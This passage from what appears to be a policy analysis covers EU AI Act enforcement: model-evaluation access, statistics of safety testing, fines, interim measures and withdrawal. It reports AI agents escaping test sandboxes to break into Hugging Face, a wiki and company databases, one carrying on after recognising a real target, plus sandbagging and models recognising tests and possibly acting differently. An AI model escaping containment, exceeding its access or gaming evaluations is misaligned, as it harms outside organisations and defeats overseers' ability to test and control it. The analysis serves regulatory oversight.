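The Office also has its own staff who can test models. It was one of three members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that ran the cybersecurity tests of AI agents in a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Nine of the Office's staff also co-wrote a 2026 paper in *Science* on how to keep risk evaluations proportionate, according to the Commission. They wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit the Office to a policy.

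### Tests so far

The Commission has cited its power to evaluate models as a warning. In September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, spokesperson Thomas Regnier listed this power among the Commission's tools, as Cornelißen reports. In the open letter that Uuk summarised in November, the signatories urged the EU to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, stronger measures.

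In early December, a spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). That rules out a compulsory evaluation of either company over the incidents up to then, but it does not cover other providers. The Commission could have begun evaluating one of them without saying so, because neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation obliges it to announce an evaluation.

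The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has tested advanced models by agreement. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA first received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, and then Anthropic's Mythos 5. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, not a legal demand.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In spring Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier said that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure to get access "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic offered access around the beginning of June,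 but Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* noted that the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model. ENISA began testing about three months after the offer. By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, but ENISA did not get it, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

An access decision under Article 92 could have specified the model version and set a deadline. The EU would still have needed secure arrangements on its side, and that need probably caused some of the delay.

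### How deep access should go

The main objection to deep access is security. A copy of the weights on a government computer or an expert's server gives thieves another target, and a stolen model would run without the company's filters or monitoring. The risk is greatest for the models the Office has most reason to test, since a model that can break into networks is valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services.

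The rules partly meet this concern. The Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them. The AI Act requires authorities to protect the data they obtain and delete it when they no longer need it, and the regulation extends this duty to the experts. But Articles 2 to 4 do not specify how strong the protection must be. Signatories of the code of practice must protect their model weights against a well-funded team of professional attackers, and the regulation sets no equivalent minimum for the Commission or its experts.

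Companies also worry about trade secrets. Source code can reveal methods that took years to develop, and an expert who sees it may later work for a competitor. EU law binds the Commission's experts to professional secrecy, even after their work ends, but Article 3 does not require them to report a later job with a rival developer. The regulation is stricter with the outside lawyers and technical experts whom a company hires to read the Commission's file. For three years after an investigation, they must report any job with that company or another company in the same market. The Commission could put a similar condition in its own experts' contracts.

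A test with little access may produce evidence about these risks that neither side can rely on. Testers who use a public interface see the model and its filters together. If the model refuses to write an attack program, they learn little about what it could do for someone who got round the filters. They also cannot tell how easily a thief could retrain the model to remove its refusals, because testing this requires the weights or a way to retrain the model. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor from the outside. If these reports are right, testers will have more reason to inspect a model's internal calculations.

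The case for deep access is stronger, provided that the Commission asks only for what each test needs. Many tests would need only an unfiltered version of the model on the company's own computers, so the weights would stay with the company, although the Commission could not be sure whether the company was watching. Testers could also work on the company's premises, supervised by its security staff, to find out how easily retraining removes the safeguards. The security objection hardly applies to models whose weights anyone can download, because the Commission can test those on its own computers without adding to the risk of theft.

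## What test results can establish

In the hypothetical case of the business network, the model failed in all 20 of the company's tests but succeeded in 36% of the AI Office's. The 36% measures the model's performance, but Article 55 of the AI Act imposes duties on the provider.

The Commission therefore needs more than the score to find a breach. It has to consider how much harm the model could cause on real networks and which safeguards could prevent it. It also has to establish what the provider could have discovered with the methods known when the model was released. If the testers used a technique that nobody knew then, the provider may have met its duty at the time, although it would now have to revise its assessment.

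The Act sets no pass mark for any test. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose some in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*. For instance, an AI agent that takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases would get the lowest safety rating, however well it did otherwise. The researchers link their ratings to EU requirements but do not intend the ratings to replace a legal assessment, and they have not yet validated the framework in practice.

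### Capability, tendency and safeguards

Evaluators have to find out what a model can do, what it tends to do and whether its safeguards work, and each question needs a different kind of test. To measure a capability, testers remove the model's refusals and give it good tools and plenty of time. To measure a tendency, they run the model as people use it, in situations that look real, and count how often it does harm it could have avoided. To test safeguards, they have skilled attackers try to get past the finished product's refusals and filters.

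A good result on one question is poor evidence about the others. A model that refuses a hundred hacking requests may still be very capable of hacking, and a filter that performs well in tests protects only the traffic it covers. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automatic filters) it relies on against chemical and biological misuse. The company had not noticed the gap earlier.

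### What the standard benchmarks cover

Developers usually report results on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how many of these questions bear on the EU code of practice. It used 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and BBQ, a test of social bias. A language model sorted the questions into 13 capabilities and nine propensities, the code's word for tendencies. On 597 questions that experts had labelled by hand, the model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

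On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate, that is, to present false statements as fact, and 31.2% tested reliability. A question could count in both categories. Five categories were empty:

- evading human oversight;
- self-replication and self-improvement;
- automated AI research;
- collusion with other AI models;
- conflict or poor coordination with other AI models.

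Prandi and colleagues then grouped the categories under the four risks that signatories of the code must always assess:

| Risk | Share of all questions | What most of these questions test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | Hallucination and social bias |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1.7% | General tendencies towards harmful or unlawful conduct |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | A general tendency towards unlawful conduct |
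| Loss of control | 0.4% | Misalignment with human values, mostly through exam questions on ethical theory |

The figure for manipulation is misleadingly high. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The researchers also grouped the capabilities by risk themselves, because the code does not include such a grouping.

The study left out specialised safety tests, such as SecureBio's, which OpenAI and Anthropic already used. Its finding that general benchmarks alone cannot support a risk assessment therefore does not mean that nobody was testing for these dangers.

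Newer work covers some of the neglected categories. Prandi and colleagues had found only 277 questions on the control of physical systems, and *SayDo* (2026) tests how safely models control robots. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Neither tests for collusion between models, although the wiki incident involved agents passing messages to one another.

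### Single tries and repeated tries

A benchmark score is usually an average over single tries, which can hide how often a model fails when it has to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times.

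The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. From the six runs, the researchers calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The exam included only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so it probably overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

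A regulator may need to know whether a model can do something at least once or whether it does so every time. One success in 16 tries can be enough to establish a dangerous capability, because a criminal can try again. But safeguards have to hold every time. If a filter stops 98% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker with 16 attempts has a 28% chance of getting through at least once.

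Failures tend to cluster on particular questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the exam, answered correctly in 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been random, it would have got every try correct in about 70% of groups of 16. It did so in 92.4% of groups, because it mostly failed on the same few questions each time.

### How many clean trials are enough

Testers may try 300 times to make a model do something dangerous and never succeed. That does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

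(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 300 trials the result is 0.99%, or about 1%. At any higher rate, the testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The bound falls only in proportion to the number of trials:

| Trials without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

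A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 1% to about 1.6%. Even 1% may be far too high for a popular product. If a service received a million dangerous requests, 300 trials without a failure would be consistent with it answering up to 10,000 of them.

Kelly and colleagues apply the same caution to perfect scores. Several models solved at least one question in all 136 groups, but the researchers give them a lower bound of 97.3% instead of treating 100% as certain.

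The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and typical of what the model will face. Three hundred rewordings of one request may provide little more evidence than a single trial. In one group of the exam, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which produced 78 failures in 108 tries. The other three variants together produced 11 in 324. Testers who had left out the difficult variant would have estimated a failure rate of about 3%, even though attackers look for such variants.

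### When testers cannot find a capability

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's abilities. If it fails, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong method. In the example of the business network, the company's 20 failed attempts gave an upper bound of 14% on the success rate, yet the Office's testers succeeded in 36% of their attempts. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because at a 36% success rate, 20 attempts would all fail only about once in 7,500 times. The company's bound applied only to short attempts with a version of the model that refused, and the Office tested under different conditions.

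Settings alone can make a large difference to test results. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 answers right in 8.0% of groups when it did no reasoning before answering, and in 44.7% at a high reasoning setting. Better tools, better prompts or further training can also bring out abilities that the first testers missed, sometimes after the model's release.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the company's own models, lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

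Searches of company records can miss things in the same way. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had got into outside systems without authorisation. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case there, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The second result deserves more confidence because the search was wider and found all four known cases again.

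### When a model recognises a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

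*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports experiments on 37 open models, distinguishes recognising a test from acting on that recognition. The evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. In *SayDo*, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the hazardous robot tasks where its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not explain the difference, because the tasks that looked most like tests may also have been the ones where the danger was most obvious. Suspicion also does not always lead to caution. In one episode, a model suspected a test and considered that refusing might be correct, but it poured a liquid as instructed because it guessed that the testers probably wanted it to.

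Experiments that manipulate the reasoning directly are better evidence of cause. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which thinking about being tested made models take fewer covert actions. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so testers cannot take silence as proof that the model did not recognise the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) investigates this problem.

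Test results can be biased in either direction. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it infers that it is being watched, or badly because it infers that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Evaluators already have to deal with models that may recognise when they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic agree that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in a set of the institute's tests. They disagree on whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The test scores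 alone cannot show which explanation is correct, and only the first would make the newer models safer in real use.

### What an outside reviewer could confirm

Anthropic's risk report concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, was low. Three METR researchers examined that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and did no testing for the review. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their text but removed nothing.

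The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right, chiefly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave much less weight to its alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. Because their agreement depends mostly on the models' limited capabilities, it will become less useful as models improve.

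METR had much better access when it assessed how far AI was automating Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check the reasoning.

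An earlier review shows how a company can reach the right conclusion on poor evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but based this on its own tests and other later evidence. It found Anthropic's staff survey too small and too loosely worded to establish this, and noticed that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". A provider could be right about a risk and still breach Article 55 by assessing it badly.

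The Commission would find such a breach harder to prove where experts do not agree on what a good assessment looks like. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make claims about this risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or disprove.

### Positive and negative results

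Regulators can rely most on results that show a model can do something. If a model breaks into a network under controlled conditions, it has that ability, provided the testers have ruled out leaked solutions and grading errors. Such a result is also the easiest to use in enforcement when it contradicts the provider's own report, because the Commission can ask which methods the provider used and why they missed the ability. A successful attack on a safeguard likewise proves that the safeguard can fail, and the number of attempts gives a rough idea of the effort required.

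Harmful behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence, because the model might have acted differently if it had treated the situation as real. Such a result justifies searching records of actual use for the same behaviour, but it does not reliably indicate how often that behaviour occurs there.

The value of a negative result depends on the quality of the attempts. If professionals make 300 ten-hour attempts with the model's refusals removed and none succeeds, a regulator can use that finding, provided that real attackers are unlikely to do better and the provider has left a safety margin. No number of failed attempts can prove that the model is incapable of the task. Regulators should be most sceptical of tests that find no harmful tendencies in a model. If the model recognises every trial as a test, 30,000 trials are no better than 300, and officials need evidence from real use instead.

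## Corrective orders, market withdrawal and fines

When tests show that a model is more dangerous than its provider reported, the European Commission can use Article 93 of the AI Act to order the provider to improve the model's safeguards or take the model off the EU market. It can also fine the provider under Article 101, but only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced an order or a fine under either article, and it was still assessing what OpenAI and Anthropic had told it about their agents' break-ins.

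### What the Commission can order

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to:

- take measures to comply with Article 53, on documentation, copyright and the training summary, or Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there;
- reduce a systemic risk, if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one;
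- restrict the supply of the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

The legal term is "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one, so it amounts to an order.

The list leaves out Article 55, which sets the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If a company has tested such a model carelessly, the Commission has no express power to order better tests. It can order the company to reduce the risk only after carrying out its own evaluation of the model. But it can restrict or withdraw the model without an evaluation if this is necessary and appropriate. A court would probably reject a withdrawal if a milder measure would have been enough. However, the Commission could restrict the model until the company has tested it properly, which would have much the same effect as ordering the tests.

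In the hypothetical case of the business network, the Commission could rely on the AI Office's test results to order stronger filters or closer monitoring of accounts.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means no longer supplying it, and recalling it means getting it back from customers or disabling it. For a model that runs on the provider's own servers, a restriction might allow only vetted cybersecurity firms to use it. A withdrawal would close the model to new customers, and a recall would also cut off existing ones.

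A recall would also hurt companies that have done nothing wrong. An airline that had built its customer-service assistant on the model would have to switch to another, and Article 93 does not guarantee it time to do so. The recall would cover only the EU market, so someone elsewhere could still use the model to attack a European network.

The Commission must normally hear a model provider before imposing a measure. *Article 94*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, a 2019 EU law on product checks. These include at least ten working days to comment on a planned measure. In an emergency the Commission can act at once, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

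### Binding commitments

Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its conduct, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

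The company in the network case might offer to limit the model's hacking abilities to verified customers and to pay an outside laboratory to retest the safeguards every three months. A company accused of having no copyright policy could not settle this way, because Article 93 allows binding commitments only on systemic risk.

It is unclear whether the European Commission could fine a provider simply for breaking a commitment. Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure that the Commission requested, but a commitment is something the provider offered. The Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 allows it to reopen proceedings if a provider breaks its commitments. To impose a fine, it might then have to prove the original breach of Article 55.

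Commitments also need to be specific enough to check. AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, gave binding commitments in June 2025 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission later found that these commitments lacked measurable targets and outside verification. AliExpress still received a €550 million fine in July 2026 for wider failings.

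### One ceiling for all fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single ceiling for fines on providers of general-purpose models: 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies if the provider:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to comply with a request for information, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
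- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Article 101 does not set a lower maximum fine for refusing to provide information or access, either in its original version or as amended in July 2026. Christoph mistakenly gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. These figures probably come from Article 99, which sets that limit for misleading answers to national authorities. If refusals carried a lower maximum, a company that expected a large fine for a dangerous model could limit what it owed by withholding the evidence.

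The ceiling is simple to calculate:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × turnover and €15 million

The two limits meet where 0.03 × turnover equals €15 million, at a turnover of €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €300,000 | €15 million |
| €400 million | €12 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

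A start-up with sales of €10 million could in theory face a fine larger than its annual revenue, although Article 101 also requires fines to be proportionate. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The maximum depends on turnover rather than profit, so a developer's losses do not reduce it.

When setting a fine within the ceiling, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or a code of practice.

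Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which add up for as long as a company disobeys, but it sets no rate for them and does not expressly give the Commission the power to impose them. The Digital Services Act gives it that power, and in *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission warned the company that it might have to make such payments if it did not comply. Without them, an order to withdraw a model is easier to defy. A fine of three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' sales, and a company that earned most of its income from one model might rather pay that than withdraw the model. The Commission could probably fine it again for continuing to refuse, but it would need a new decision each time.

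### From opening a case to the courts

The Commission can request information, test a model and order measures without opening formal proceedings. It opens them only when it is considering a fine.

Suppose the Commission does so against the company in the network case because the company's half-hour tests may have breached Article 55. After investigating, the Commission sends the company preliminary findings. If they arrive on Monday 11 January 2027 and the Commission allows only the minimum 21 days to reply, the period starts the next working day and the reply is due on Monday 1 February.

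The reply must be in writing and no longer than 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each (roughly 40,000 words), not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The implementing regulation does not provide for an oral hearing. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

In its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA Europe asked for deadlines of at least four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases, and for exceptions to the page limit. The Commission raised the minimum deadline from 14 days to 21 and can extend it on request, but it added no exception to the page limit.

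While it prepares the reply, the company can ask to see the Commission's file. Once its outside lawyers and experts have access to the full file, they have one week to request redacted copies of documents that the company itself has not received. The right of access does not cover the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel. If the Commission plans to disclose a third party's confidential information from the file, the third party has a week to object.

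The regulation sets no deadline for the final decision. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must formally close the case. It can reopen the case later, for example if the provider gave misleading information or the model's systemic risk has changed significantly. The draft allowed this "at any time", according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The final text omits those words, but its list of reasons for reopening a case is still not exhaustive.

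A company can challenge a fine in the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The five-year limit

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. The period for a false answer starts on the day the company gives it, but a missing training summary is a continuing breach, so the period starts only when the company publishes one. A request for information, a request for access to a model or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten years in total.

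The limitation period for imposing a fine pauses while a court reviews the Commission's decision, so if judges annul a fine because of a procedural error, the Commission may still have time to correct the error and impose the fine again. Each investigative step restarts the period. CCIA Europe wanted these steps only to pause it, but the Commission kept the rule. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and each attempt to enforce payment restarts that period too.

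### Keeping a model off the market before a case opens

Under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including a ban on making a model available in the EU. The evidence must point to an infringement at first sight, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act. Article 5(3) sets no time limit on these measures.

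This power has a doubtful basis in the AI Act. An implementing regulation may only fill in the details of the law it implements. The Commission cites Article 92(6), on arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), on proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither mentions interim measures, and a ban imposed before proceedings open does not seem to be part of them. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, expressly allows the Commission to order interim measures and to fine companies that disobey them.

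CCIA Europe similarly objected that the AI Act allows such measures only against AI systems. It asked the Commission to delete Article 5(3) from the draft, or at least require a "direct and immediate" risk and a hearing. The Commission kept the provision.

Article 93 already allows the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model without opening proceedings or proving an infringement, so part of this objection is wrong. Article 94 also weakens the complaint about hearings, because it gives the provider a right to be heard, if necessary after an urgent measure. An interim ban may therefore be lawful as an urgent use of Article 93.

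That argument does not cover every interim measure. It would not justify an urgent order to repeat the safety tests required by Article 55, because Article 93 contains no such power. Article 101 also lists a fine for failing to comply with a measure under Article 93, but none for disobeying an interim measure. The Commission would therefore be safer basing an urgent ban on Article 93 and citing Article 5(3) only as additional support.

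As with an access decision, a provider that challenged the ban in court would have to obey it unless the court suspended it. Suspensions are hard to keep. Amazon persuaded the General Court to suspend its duty to publish information about advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned the suspension (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Pornographic sites that asked for similar relief were refused.

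Interim measures can also be slow. Competition law allows them only where there is a risk of serious and irreparable harm, and the Commission has rarely used the power, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants?*. One exception was a case about Meta's exclusion of rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, which the Commission opened in December 2025, as European Interest's *Commission implements interim measures to ensure free access to WhatsApp* reports. About six months later, on 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore access.

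The threat of an order alone can work faster. On 22 April 2024 the European Commission announced that it intended to impose interim measures on TikTok Lite, a version of the video app that rewarded users for watching. TikTok had suspended the reward feature by 24 April, according to the Commission's record of the case. On 5 August the Commission accepted TikTok's commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently (Cullen International, 2024). The case took 105 days, but TikTok had to give up only one feature, which would be much easier than withdrawing a company's main model.

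### What the Digital Services Act suggests about speed and severity

The Digital Services Act is the closest precedent, because the Commission enforces it directly against large technology companies and many of the duties concern assessing and reducing risks. By late July 2026 it had produced three fines:

| Company | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Fine | Total time | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
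| X | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | 5 December 2025 | Almost 24 months | €120 million |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 19 months | €200 million |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | 20 July 2026 | 28 months | €550 million |

At this pace, if the Commission opened its first AI case in January 2027, it would impose a fine between August 2028 and May 2029. By then the company would probably have replaced the model several times. Some cases take longer. On 3 December 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings on scam advertisements in a case it had opened 31 months earlier, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) reports that the Commission had accepted Meta's commitments on that issue only days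 before, so settling one issue evidently does not protect a company from a case about another.

A case over a missing training summary or a refusal to give access should be faster, because the breach is easy to prove. A dispute over whether a company tested its model well enough could easily take as long as the AliExpress case, which also depended on the quality of a risk assessment.

Politics may slow enforcement too. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, written before the first DSA fine, attributes the delays in enforcement partly to the law's complexity and partly to transatlantic tensions over trade and the war in Ukraine. Most leading AI developers are American, so the Commission is likely to face similar pressure. It has still imposed large fines on American companies. In July 2026, it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest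 platforms, according to Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova of the law firm Sorainen.

The first fines under the AI Act will probably be well below the ceiling. According to Jahangir, the Commission considered the early stage of enforcement when it set AliExpress's fine, and providers of AI models can argue that it should do the same for them. The ceiling is 3% of turnover, half the 6% allowed under the Digital Services Act, so a fine as large as AliExpress's would be legal only for a provider with a turnover of at least €18.3 billion.

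Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can order changes to a model without waiting for a case to end, so corrections could come sooner than fines. Under the Digital Services Act, a company submits an action plan after the Commission finds it in breach. The Commission accepted Temu's plan five months after fining the company, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), and accepted X's plan seven months after its fine.

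The precedent offers little guidance on withdrawal. Peers writes that banning a platform has a "very high threshold" and involves a court. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model without going to court first, so it has more power over models than over platforms, but it has no experience of using that power.

### When the weights are already public

A provider that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it by switching off access. Withdrawal is much less effective if anyone can download the weights. The Commission can still legally order it, because the definition reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* covers models that companies supply free of charge in the course of business.

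The Commission could order the company to delete the weights from its website and its page on Hugging Face, close any paid service that uses the model, and warn known users. But the company cannot retrieve or disable copies on other people's computers. Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission also could not use it to make a third party take down a copy uploaded elsewhere.

CCIA Europe warned that interim measures could be "technically unworkable" for open-source models. A full recall would be, but an order to withdraw a model would still have some effect. Many businesses would stop building on it, and large hosting sites would probably remove it. The largest models need expensive chips, which many users rent from cloud companies. Those companies might also refuse to run a withdrawn model, even though Article 93 does not bind them.

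How useful withdrawal is depends on the problem. If the developer has no copyright policy, withdrawal stops it from distributing the model further until it adopts one. If the model helps people make biological weapons, withdrawal mainly affects law-abiding users, because anyone who wants the model for an attack can keep a copy. The Commission could also order the developer to release a safer version, but copies of the dangerous version would remain. It might do more good by ordering the developer to help others detect and block misuse.

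The Commission can therefore act most effectively on such a model before release, but it may have little time to do so. Under the code of practice, officials could receive a signatory's first safety framework only a week before the weights are released, and the report on the model may not arrive until the day of release. To stop the release, they would have to rely mostly on the framework, the company's earlier notification about training compute, and whatever it had told them in informal talks.

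## The first enforcement case, over AI agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during the companies' own tests. The European Commission has questioned both companies under the AI Act. In early December it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against them, but it had not opened any by 6 December 2026. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers the tests.

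### What the companies disclosed

In July, Hugging Face detected and stopped an intruder in its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models. The company had been testing how well they could hack, and had made them less likely to refuse for the test. The models got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI said was for internal research only and never meant for release.

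The announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models had entered the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company's database with several hundred rows of real data, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. In another, an internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

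Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing their assigned task but had misidentified the environment they were in. This distinction may not help the company legally, because Article 55 requires a provider to assess and reduce systemic risks whether they come from a model's aims or from a badly configured test.

### From private briefings to formal questions

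Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public. European officials said little in public at first. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response to the Hugging Face break-in "has been silence", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission could not yet compel anyone to answer, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

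The Commission did not say whether its general round of requests in late August included OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Cornelißen, it was already talking to both companies informally.

The Commission's tone sharpened in September, after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also taken over a German-language wiki. AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier on "many losses of control". On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with actual incidents. A week later, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test.

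On 9 October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the Commission's requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). She repeated the main topics in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, again without naming any company. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

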